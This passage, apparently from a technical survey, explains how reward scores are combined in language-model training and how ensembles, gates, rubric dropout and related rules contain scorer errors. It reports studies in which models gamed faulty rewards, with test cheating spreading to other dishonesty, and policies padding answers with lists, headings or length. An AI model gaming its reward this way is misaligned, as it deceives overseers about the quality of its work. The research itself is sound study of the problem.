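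The reward was faulty on code correctness, but the harm reached honesty and cooperation, which it did not score. No aggregation rule could have prevented this, because there were no honesty or cooperation scores to aggregate.

When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, in over 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reward and its fault had not changed, so the spread from cheating to other misconduct must have depended on what the exploit meant in context. Cheating is closely related to other kinds of dishonesty only when it goes against instructions.

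This suggests that ordinary errors in a multi-attribute reward are less likely to spread so far. A policy that learns to add headings or write longer answers isn't breaking any rule, and nothing in its training connects the habit with deception. The evidence is indirect, though. The tests in CHERRL, the environment with a deliberately biased judge, measured answer quality, not misconduct. Both 2025 studies also gave the model unusually clear examples or descriptions of cheating, which may have strengthened the link.

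In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues model how traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, with total computing held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that earn reward in many environments, including the pursuit of reward itself. If training is divided equally among ten tasks, a trick that exploits one task's scorer earns reward in a tenth of the updates, while a general habit of working out what each scorer rewards can earn it in all of them. Adding more tasks and scorers could then reduce crude tricks, such as repeating words a scorer favours, but encourage this general habit, which is harder to detect.

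Variety also helped in Anthropic's experiments, where a broader range of safety training reduced the misconduct that remained after training on chat prompts alone. The two claims are compatible if variety strengthens whatever behavior every task rewards. Varied training would then strengthen good conduct when every task rewards it, and reward-seeking when every task has a scorer that can be fooled.

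## Do several reward models correct one another's errors?

Developers can replace an unreliable scorer with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several. All members of an ensemble estimate the same quantity, so if four of them give an answer 7 for clarity and the fifth gives it 10, the fifth is probably wrong. The scorers in a multi-attribute reward each measure something different. An answer that gets 9 for correctness and 3 for brevity may be correct and long, so neither score is evidence against the other. Adding attributes therefore can't correct a mistake in one of them the way adding ensemble members can.

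A designer can average several scorers of the same attribute, such as five clarity scorers, and put the result into the weighted sum. This may reduce the error in the clarity score before it reaches the total, but it doesn't correct a wrong weight or add an attribute that the reward omits.

### How much does averaging help?

Suppose $K$ scorers each make errors with variance $s$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $c$. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of $K$ terms of size $s$ and $K(K-1)$ terms of size $cs$. Averaging divides the sum by $K$, and so its variance by $K^2$:

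$$\frac{Ks + K(K-1)cs}{K^2} = s\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

Averaging five scorers reduces the error variance from $s$ to $0.2s$ if their errors are independent, but only to $0.84s$ if the correlation between their errors is $c = 0.8$. Adding scorers reduces only the error they don't share, so even a thousand would leave a variance of about $0.8s$.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means when someone picks the answer with the highest average score out of $N$. If the errors have a variance of $v$ and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ on average, apart from any error common to all the answers. With $s = 1$, the limits are:

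| Scorers | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Five, $c = 0.8$ | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Five, independent | 1.1 | 1.7 |

More search raises the limit in every row, so an ensemble reduces the possible harm from optimisation pressure without capping it.

Disagreement among the scorers is a poor guide to their reliability. The expected variance among their scores is $s(1-c)(K-1)/K$, which for five scorers is $0.8s$ if their errors are independent and $0.16s$ if $c = 0.8$. This variance and the variance of the average always add up to $s$, so scorers that share most of their errors agree closely but have an unreliable average. Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If all five scorers give an answer 10, its quality may be 10, or it may be 7 with every score 3 too high. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such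 as a human check.

### Averages, minimums and penalties

Developers can also combine the members' scores more cautiously than by averaging. They can take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance among the scores}.$$

Return to answer B, whose clarity deserves a 7 but which gets a 10 from any scorer that likes headings. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rules give:

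| Scorers that like headings | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 7.6 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Four of five | 9.4 | 7 | 8.7 |
| All five | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Taking the minimum gives the right score as long as one scorer doesn't add points for headings, but it would also let a single scorer that scores too low determine the result. No rule for combining the scores helps if all five add points for headings.

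*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues'. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and chose the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of these choices to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on the same data, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

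When Coste and colleagues used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a typical single model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with accurate labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then declined when the ensemble used plain averaging, but not when it used the minimum or the penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced the decline but did not stop it. Adding a weak penalty on drift from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a weight 20 times as large, which also limited the improvement. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

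Averaging did worse, apparently because the policy trained on the average moved towards answers that only some of the five models overrated. With noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the average, but only about 20% during training with the penalty.

This experiment favoured ensembles because the label errors were random. Human raters often share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn them. The gold model also gave only an overall score, so the results don't show which dimensions the ensemble protected.

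### Different pretraining and shared mistakes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used labels from people and gave some of their reward models different pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then turned each one into five reward models with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each task.

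The 25 models were almost equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but they diverged on answers selected for high scores. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the summary it scored highest out of 64 for each Reddit post, and its picks averaged 2.88. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About half of the visible overestimate (2.88 against 2.35) was therefore shared by models with the same pretraining.

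Ensembles of five reward models showed this difference. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy. A single reward model of the same size reached 85.3%.

| Rule | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Average minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

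Giving the reward models different pretraining helped under every rule for combining their scores. Plain averaging did best, except with smaller reward models, where cautious rules did slightly better. This may be why Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller models, found cautious rules more useful.

Reinforcement learning put the ensembles under more pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant with the smallest reward models and two strengths of the penalty on drift, and had the larger reward model score the results:

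| Reward | Penalty weight 0.05 | Penalty weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty lowered quality in every row, but by much less when the ensemble's reward models had different pretraining. These figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model learned from the same labels as the ensemble. A separate language model acting as judge detected more reward hacking.

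Some flawed answers got high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. The chat assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline answers but err in the same direction on answers far from their training data, which the policy ends up producing.

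In a third task, an error spread from one dimension to another. The researchers trained a model to write news summaries that were factually consistent with the article. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be marked inconsistent. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded this, and ensembling brought only small gains. The reward models were all estimating factual consistency, so averaging their scores could not reward informative detail.

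### Averaging the models instead of their scores

An ensemble of five large reward models needs about five times the memory and computing of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced these demands by putting three scoring heads on one shared language model, and the trained policy reached about the same gold score as with three full reward models. Heads that share a representation probably share many errors, so the similar scores may mainly reflect how alike the full models already were. *UMM-RM* (2025), in a survey of such methods, reports that ensembles resist hacking better when each member has its own small set of adjustments inside the network than when members differ only in their heads.

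*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. The reward models all come from one pretrained model but differ in training settings, data order and starting checkpoint. Averaging their parameters produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This would give the same result as averaging scores if each score were a weighted sum of the model's inputs, but in a deep network the results differ. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. It works here because models with the same pretraining stay close enough in parameter space that their average works about as well as they do.

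Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' parameters handles mislabelled examples better than averaging their scores. Each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the parameters weakens whatever the runs don't have in common, whereas averaging scores keeps what each model memorised. In their summarisation tests, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Quality still rose and then fell during training, but averaging up to ten models raised the peak and delayed the fall.

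The argument also implies a limit, since a preference for long summaries that every run learned would survive the averaging. And because WARM needs a common pretrained model, it can't use the different pretraining that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*

### Panels of recent models

A panel of language models from different companies might seem more independent, because the models differ in more than a random seed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

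The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such judges are worth

$$\frac{1}{0.39 + 0.61/9} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones, and no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. The first five already provided 90% of the panel's value. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure.

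The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. A typical judge was right about 68% of the time, so voting helped, but the best judge reached 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent judges, even when they could learn from the correct answers. Developers rarely know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, on which the judges agree with one another more than with the human majority.

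Afrin and Shihab tested selection directly by having five reward models from three families choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The small model that wrote the answers produced a correct one for only 44 problems. Averaging the reward models' scores selected a correct answer for 12 of those. Taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement each succeeded on 13, and the single reward model that had done best on other problems succeeded on 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules, and every rule failed on most of the 44 problems. Across all possible panels, going from one reward model to five raised the share of problems with a correct choice by 2.8 percentage points.

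Training on a panel has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics using language models to judge its solutions instead of checking them against known answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The trained model had evidently found tricks that worked on all the evaluators. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces reward hacking when the members are unbiased, but a mistake they share limits how much true reward the ensemble can recover.

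### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* describes a method for rubrics that is similar to ensembling. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, always leaving at least three, and rewards the policy on the rest. It removes the same criteria for every answer to the prompt, so GRPO still compares the answers on equal terms. In effect, each step uses a different scorer instead of the average of many. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

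Dropout is meant to make it harder to gain reward by satisfying one criterion with a trick. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion with weight 4 and the other because of four criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 2 points on average. But the lead that depends on one criterion is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of 1. The model being trained therefore gets a noisier signal about the trick and should learn it more slowly. The researchers offer this only as intuition. It suggests that dropout would delay hacking rather than prevent it, since the trick still earns the same reward on average.

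They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics with nearly 30 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, used different rubrics to grade answers to test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on science.

| Criteria removed | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 | Fall from peak by step 600 |
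|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. When the researchers extended training to two passes through the data, the model with dropout stayed ahead. The effect was smaller in medicine, where removing half the criteria raised the average over the same steps from 28.2 to 30.1.

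The benefits varied by dimension. At step 600, removing half the science criteria had raised the share of satisfied criteria about comparisons from 41.9% to 55.9%, but the share for examples only from 59.5% to 63.4%. In medicine, attention to the patient's context improved from 31.3% to 44.0%, but communication hardly changed. Without dropout, answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Such answers satisfy criteria about structure at the expense of those about content.

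Even with dropout, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 34.7% of the science criteria at step 600, according to the stronger judge, compared with 43.4% without dropout. When about 60% of the medical criteria were dropped, the model scored slightly below the one trained without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ also did worse than using neither method.

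Many rubrics state one requirement several times, which makes random removal less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, so the requirement is removed half the time. In the main comparison, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points for all three model sizes in both subjects.

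Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers repeated the training only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. Its two runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, and its two with Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The reported 2.8-point advantage of Block Dropout is measured against the lower ordinary run, while the reported 3-point gain of ordinary dropout over no treatment is based on the higher one. The untreated model scored 23.2, so the lower run would show no gain. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

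Random removal also depends on having many criteria. Li and colleagues, who showed how summed rewards can favour short guesses, tried Rubric Dropout on their reward for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy exploited the brevity and negative-answer scores, and correctness collapsed much as it did under the plain sum. With only three scores, random removal will sometimes drop correctness, and the policy then earns reward only for brief or negative answers.

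## Which rules for combining scores confine an error?

Averaging several scorers can shrink an error in one dimension, but some of it usually remains. The aggregation rule determines how much the remaining error changes the total score.

Suppose an answer deserves 0.2 for correctness, 0.9 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows its total when all three scores are accurate and when one is 0.5 too high. The gate in the last row multiplies correctness by the mean of the other two scores.

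| Rule | Accurate scores | Brevity 0.5 too high | Correctness 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.315 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The mean rises by 0.17 whichever score is wrong. The minimum stays at 0.20 when the error is in brevity, because correctness is still the lowest score, but it rises to 0.50 when the error is in correctness. The product doubles with the brevity error and more than triples with the correctness error.

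The non-additive rules therefore shift the risk to the gating dimension or the weakest one. Designers choose the gating dimension in advance, so they can pick one with a reliable scorer. But under a minimum or a product, the weakest dimension varies from answer to answer, so every scorer has to be accurate about poor answers.

A gate can even magnify an error. *What Broke & Why* repaired its failing search agent with the rule

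$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{sum of the other scores}),$$

where $F_1$ measures the quality of the answer and $\sigma$ is the curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the other scores add up to 1. If $F_1$ should be 0.2 but comes out as 0.7, the total rises from 0.31 to 1.17, which is more than the original error of 0.5.

A strict priority order compares answers on correctness first and uses the other dimensions only to break ties. Errors in the brevity score then rarely matter, but an answer with 0.21 for correctness and zero for everything else ranks above the one in the example. Ties are more common when correctness is scored yes or no, and brevity decides between two wrong answers, as it did under the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that failed for Li and colleagues.

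### False zeros, lenient scorers and different scales

Errors can also make a score too low. If a scorer wrongly gives a perfect answer zero on one of three dimensions, the mean falls by a third, but the minimum and the product fall to zero. This is more likely to happen with more dimensions. If ten scorers each made this mistake independently 5% of the time, 40% of perfect answers would get a product of zero.

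*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ranking lists of recommendations, limits this damage by giving every score a small minimum. It then takes a weighted geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. With a minimum of 0.01, an answer with two perfect scores and one zero would get 0.22 instead of 0. The method does not guarantee improvement on every objective.

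A scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm under GRPO when scores are added, but it can change the ranking when they are multiplied. For example, if one answer scores 0.1 and 0.9 and another scores 0.3 and 0.4, their products are 0.09 and 0.12, so the second answer wins. If the first scorer adds 0.3 to both answers, the products become 0.36 and 0.24, and the first answer wins.

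If a scorer uses the wrong scale and doubles every score on one dimension, this changes a sum as much as doubling that dimension's weight would, but it leaves a product's ranking unchanged. Under the minimum, a dimension with inflated scores may never be the lowest, and then it has no effect on the combined score. A product is therefore safer when scorers differ in scale, and a sum is safer when they differ in leniency.

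Products also limit the harm from wrong weights in some cases. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve several properties of a molecule at once, avoids the arithmetic mean because it can push the policy to maximise an easy property and sacrifice another. With linear returns and a doubled weight on the first dimension, maximising a sum gives that dimension all ten units of space from the earlier examples, while maximising the product $x_1^2 x_2 x_3$ splits them 5, 2.5 and 2.5.

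*C-MORAL* also considers a smooth minimum, which falls between a minimum and a sum. A common form is

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(e^{-\alpha s_1}+e^{-\alpha s_2}+e^{-\alpha s_3}\right),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ brings it closer to the true minimum. With $\alpha = 5$ and the scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, a small error in correctness passes into the total at 80% of its size, an error in brevity at 18% and an error in clarity at 2%.

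The choice of formula matters. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a smooth maximum in the form of a weighted average, which becomes a smooth minimum if the exponents are negative:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i e^{-\alpha s_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha s_i}}.$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the example answer gets 0.27. Raising its brevity score to 1.0 lowers the total to 0.23, because brevity now gets almost no weight and the average moves towards the correctness score. A policy trained on this formula could increase its reward by making its answers worse on a dimension where they were already good.

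### Ranking the same responses by four rules

In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four rules for combining scores on the same set of responses. Their model writes supportive replies to upset users, based on the conversation and on images. Five scores cover what the model sees in the images, how well it understands the user's emotion, how well it understands the user's situation, its strategy for helping, and the reply itself. Their gated rule averages the first three scores and multiplies that average by the strategy and reply scores.

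The researchers kept 1,829 correctly formatted responses to 369 prompts and used each rule to select the top quarter. They counted a selected response as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score was in the bottom quarter of the whole set.

| Rule | Critical failures | Average strategy score | Average reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
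| Minimum | 0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Gate | 0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

The mean let through 11 responses with good understanding but a poor strategy or reply. The geometric mean and the minimum avoided these, but their selections scored slightly lower than the mean's on both dimensions. This may be because the image score is either 0 or 1, and under either rule a zero rules out a response however good the reply is.

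The same strategy and reply scores define the failures and determine the gate, so the test can't reveal mistakes in those scores. Ren and colleagues partly address this with three measures that don't depend on the judge. On these, the 11 failures scored 3% to 9% lower than the gate's selections.

The gate also helped less when responses were compared only with others to the same prompt, as in GRPO. A critical failure got the highest advantage in 14.9% of the groups under the mean and in 11.1% under the gate. If all five responses to a prompt are poor, one of them still comes first under any aggregation rule.

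### A sum that acts like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from the goal that an answer should be good on every dimension. They define an answer as good on a dimension if people would prefer it to a reference answer. A standard reward model already estimates the probability of this as $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_k$ is the answer's score and $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. They train the policy on the sum of the logarithms:

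$$u = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments on different dimensions are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Training with a drift penalty of weight 1 multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^u$, which is this product. An answer therefore becomes more likely only to the extent that it is both helpful and harmless.

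Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two dimensions, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The reward model's original scores are log-odds, which are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first answer and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs sum to about 4.4, so training on the sums would favour neither answer. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed scores favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

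The independence assumption hardly matters in this example. However the two judgments are related, the chance that an answer is good on both is between 80% and 90% for the first answer and between 44% and 45% for the second. The assumption matters more with many criteria. If an answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of ten criteria, the product is 35%, but the true chance that it is good on all ten could be anything from 0% to 90%.

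The transformation confines errors in dimensions where an answer is already good. A small error in $r_k$ changes $u$ by that error times the estimated probability that the answer is *not* good on dimension $k$. That factor is 0.01 for an answer with a 99% chance of being good and 0.55 for one with a 45% chance. Once an answer matches the reference on a dimension, raising its score there can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. An error in the score of a very poor answer changes the total by almost the full error.

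Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the rule by training a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to be helpful and harmless. Each of the two reward models had 220 million parameters. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the original scores, keeping the best of nine weightings. They used a larger reward model to check whether each answer beat the starting model's median in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

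The transformed scores beat the weighted sum at every level of drift, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of up to 191 samples. Their advantage at low drift suggests that the "and" effect helps before reward hacking begins. With more drift, the policy trained on the weighted sum got worse and the gap widened. The transformed scores also produced more balanced answers, whereas the weighted sum often raised one score much further than the other. In separate runs with one reward at a time, the transformation reduced two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

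The larger reward model learned from the same human preferences as the two small ones, so it may share some of their biases. The method needs no weights, but designers have to choose the reference values, which have a similar effect. If the reference for helpfulness is low, most answers already count as helpful, so training concentrates on harmlessness. In a test on helpfulness alone, using a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than not transforming the scores.

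### What happens when one objective changes scale?

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a rule that gives extra weight to objectives that are going badly. It transforms each objective's value $x$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

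A gain of 2 adds 1.1 to the total, but a loss of 2 subtracts 6.4. Like a minimum, the rule mainly protects the worst objective, but gains on the others always raise the total. The researchers call this type of rule soft maximin, since the goal is to maximise the minimum without ignoring the other objectives.

They used four small grid worlds that Vamplew and colleagues designed to test whether agents avoid side effects. An agent carries bottles that it may drop, pushes a box out of its way, or walks through doors. It receives a task score for reaching the goal quickly and a side-effect score for leaving things undisturbed. The researchers also record a true performance score that the agent never sees. In the doors task, for example, the fastest route leaves doors open, which lowers the true performance score. The best route takes two more moves and closes them.

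Smith and colleagues compared soft maximin with a plain sum and with a priority rule from Vamplew and colleagues. The priority rule first brings the side-effect score up to a threshold and then maximises the task score. Smith and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two scores multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, as if its scorer had used the wrong scale. The table shows how many of the four tasks each rule solved after learning. A rule solved a task if it came within 10% of the best true performance in any of these runs.

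| Change | Sum | Soft maximin | Priority with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Side-effect score × 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side-effect score × 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Side-effect score × 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Side-effect score × 100 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Task score × 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Task score × 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Task score × 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Task score × 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The priority rule was sensitive only to the scale of the side-effect score, which it puts first. It solved every task regardless of the scale of the task score, which comes second. But it failed on three tasks when the side-effect score shrank to a tenth, probably because the scores for serious side effects then no longer fell below the threshold.

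Smith and colleagues expected soft maximin to cope better with rescaling than the priority rule, but they acknowledge that the results did not support this. Soft maximin was less sensitive than the sum to an inflated task score, but more sensitive than the priority rule. Its advantage was clearer during training, when it performed better than the priority rule on three of the four unscaled tasks. In the task with breakable bottles, agents using the priority rule sometimes stalled early because every way of finishing seemed too risky.

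The plain sum solved all four tasks when the side-effect score counted 100 times as much. Its failures in the unscaled tasks came from a bad weight, and the other rules mostly reduced the need for a good one. That would help designers who don't know the right weight. But these worlds are tiny, and a constant change of scale is a simpler error than a bias that favours some outputs over others.

A final experiment shows a drawback of making a rule insensitive to large scores. An agent had to balance food, drink and gold, and the researchers gradually raised the value of gold to 16 times its starting level. Under an older rule called MORE, which limits how much gains can add to the total, the agent hardly changed its behavior. Under soft maximin, which has no such limit, it collected several times as much gold and only slightly less food and drink. MORE would have contained the error better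 if the high value of gold had been a scoring mistake, but the gold really was valuable, so the agent using MORE missed a large benefit.

### When one criterion depends on another

The rules so far treat all dimensions alike or single out one or two for the whole task, but in a rubric the dependencies can differ from one criterion to the next. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues defines criteria as mutually independent units, yet a criterion such as "uses the evidence to support the advice" makes little sense if the answer gets the evidence wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up the scores still gives credit for such a criterion, which they call false credit propagation. This can happen even when every verdict is reasonable by itself, because an answer can use a false claim skilfully.

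Before training, the GEAR method has a language model read each prompt and rubric and draw links between criteria. A prerequisite link means one criterion supports another, either weakly or strongly. An activation link means one criterion determines whether another applies. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the patient is pregnant. Each type of link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit the second criterion keeps if the first fails completely. It is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links.

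If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$ between 0 and 1, GEAR replaces it with

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j}\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where the product covers every criterion $j$ on which $i$ depends. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Penalties work the same way as credit, so an answer loses fewer points for a fault when the condition for the penalty is probably absent.

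Suppose "states the evidence correctly" gets 0.3 and "uses the evidence to support the advice" gets 0.9, with a strong prerequisite link and equal weights. The link multiplies the second score by $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, which lowers it to 0.40. The reward is then 0.35, compared with 0.60 under a plain sum. A hard gate that gives no credit for the second criterion unless the first scores at least 0.5 would give 0.15.

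The same example shows how a mistake by the judge changes the combined score under each rule. In the first row, the evidence is mostly wrong and scores 0.3, but the judge overrates how well the answer uses it. In the second row, the answer deserves 0.9 on both criteria, but the judge underrates the evidence.

| Mistake | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence scored 0.9 instead of 0.1 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.18 |
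| Evidence scored 0.3 instead of 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.52 |

The hard gate completely contains the first mistake but makes the second two and a half times as harmful as the sum does. GEAR falls between the hard gate and the sum in both cases. The best rule therefore depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the final models. The table gives averages over three runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

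| Rule | Medical | Writing | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

GEAR's lead over the sum is about ten times the variation between runs, and results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar (66.6, 64.1 and 73.9). Other judges, including GPT-4.1 on the medical prompts, produced the same ranking. In a blind test, people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties. These are overall scores and preferences, so they don't show which dimensions improved.

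### Why did hard gates do worse than no gates?

Lv and colleagues attribute the poor results of hard gates to noisy judges. A small mistake that moves a score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes all the credit that depends on that score. The medical rubrics had about 11 criteria and 11 links each, so one wrong verdict on a central criterion could cancel several correct ones. In 300 hand-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved on dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

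Hard gates removed more false credit than GEAR, but GEAR still removed most of it. When a prerequisite failed in the hand-labelled cases, the plain sum still gave a dependent criterion credit worth an average of 8.2% of the rubric's total positive weight. GEAR reduced this to 1.0%.

A further test suggests that much of the harm came from turning graded scores into yes-or-no decisions. Lv and colleagues made GEAR stricter by raising every retention factor to the fourth power, which cut it from 0.2 to 0.0016 for strong prerequisites and from 0.6 to 0.13 for weak ones. The average score fell from 72.6 to 68.0 but stayed above the 64.0 of hard gates, which use a cutoff instead of a graded discount.

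This helps explain why the gate worked so well in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the gating score came from an automatic correctness check and so was rarely wrong. A gate that depends on a score from a small language model is much riskier.

### When the links are wrong

A wrong link between criteria lowers credit that an answer has earned, while a missing link leaves false credit in place. Lv and colleagues tested the effect of wrong links by rewiring the intended links at random, keeping their number and types. The average score fell to 65.6, slightly below the plain sum's 66.4. Soft discounts on random links therefore did less harm than hard gates on the intended links. The score was 70.0 when the intended links were kept but all three types shared one retention factor, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which criteria depend on which.

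Two people checked 180 of the links GEAR used and found 92% valid, and 87% of the valid links had the right type. They checked only links that the language model had drawn, so the check can't measure how many were missing.

Designers can also keep the plain sum and write the conditions into the criteria, for example by changing "uses the evidence" to "uses the evidence, having stated it correctly". This raised the Qwen model's average to 69.9, a gain more than half as large as GEAR's. GEAR probably did better because it keeps the two verdicts separate, so the judge doesn't have to decide both questions at once.

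GEAR covers only one kind of dependency, in which failing one criterion reduces the credit or penalty for another. It can't represent alternative criteria, such as "gives a dose" and "explains why no dose is safe", where a good answer should satisfy exactly one.

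## Does aiming for good enough on each dimension limit the damage?

Under most aggregation rules, a higher score always earns more reward, so a policy can keep gaining by exploiting a faulty scorer. Designers could instead stop rewarding improvement beyond a threshold on each dimension. This is a form of satisficing, which means seeking an outcome that meets thresholds rather than the highest possible score.

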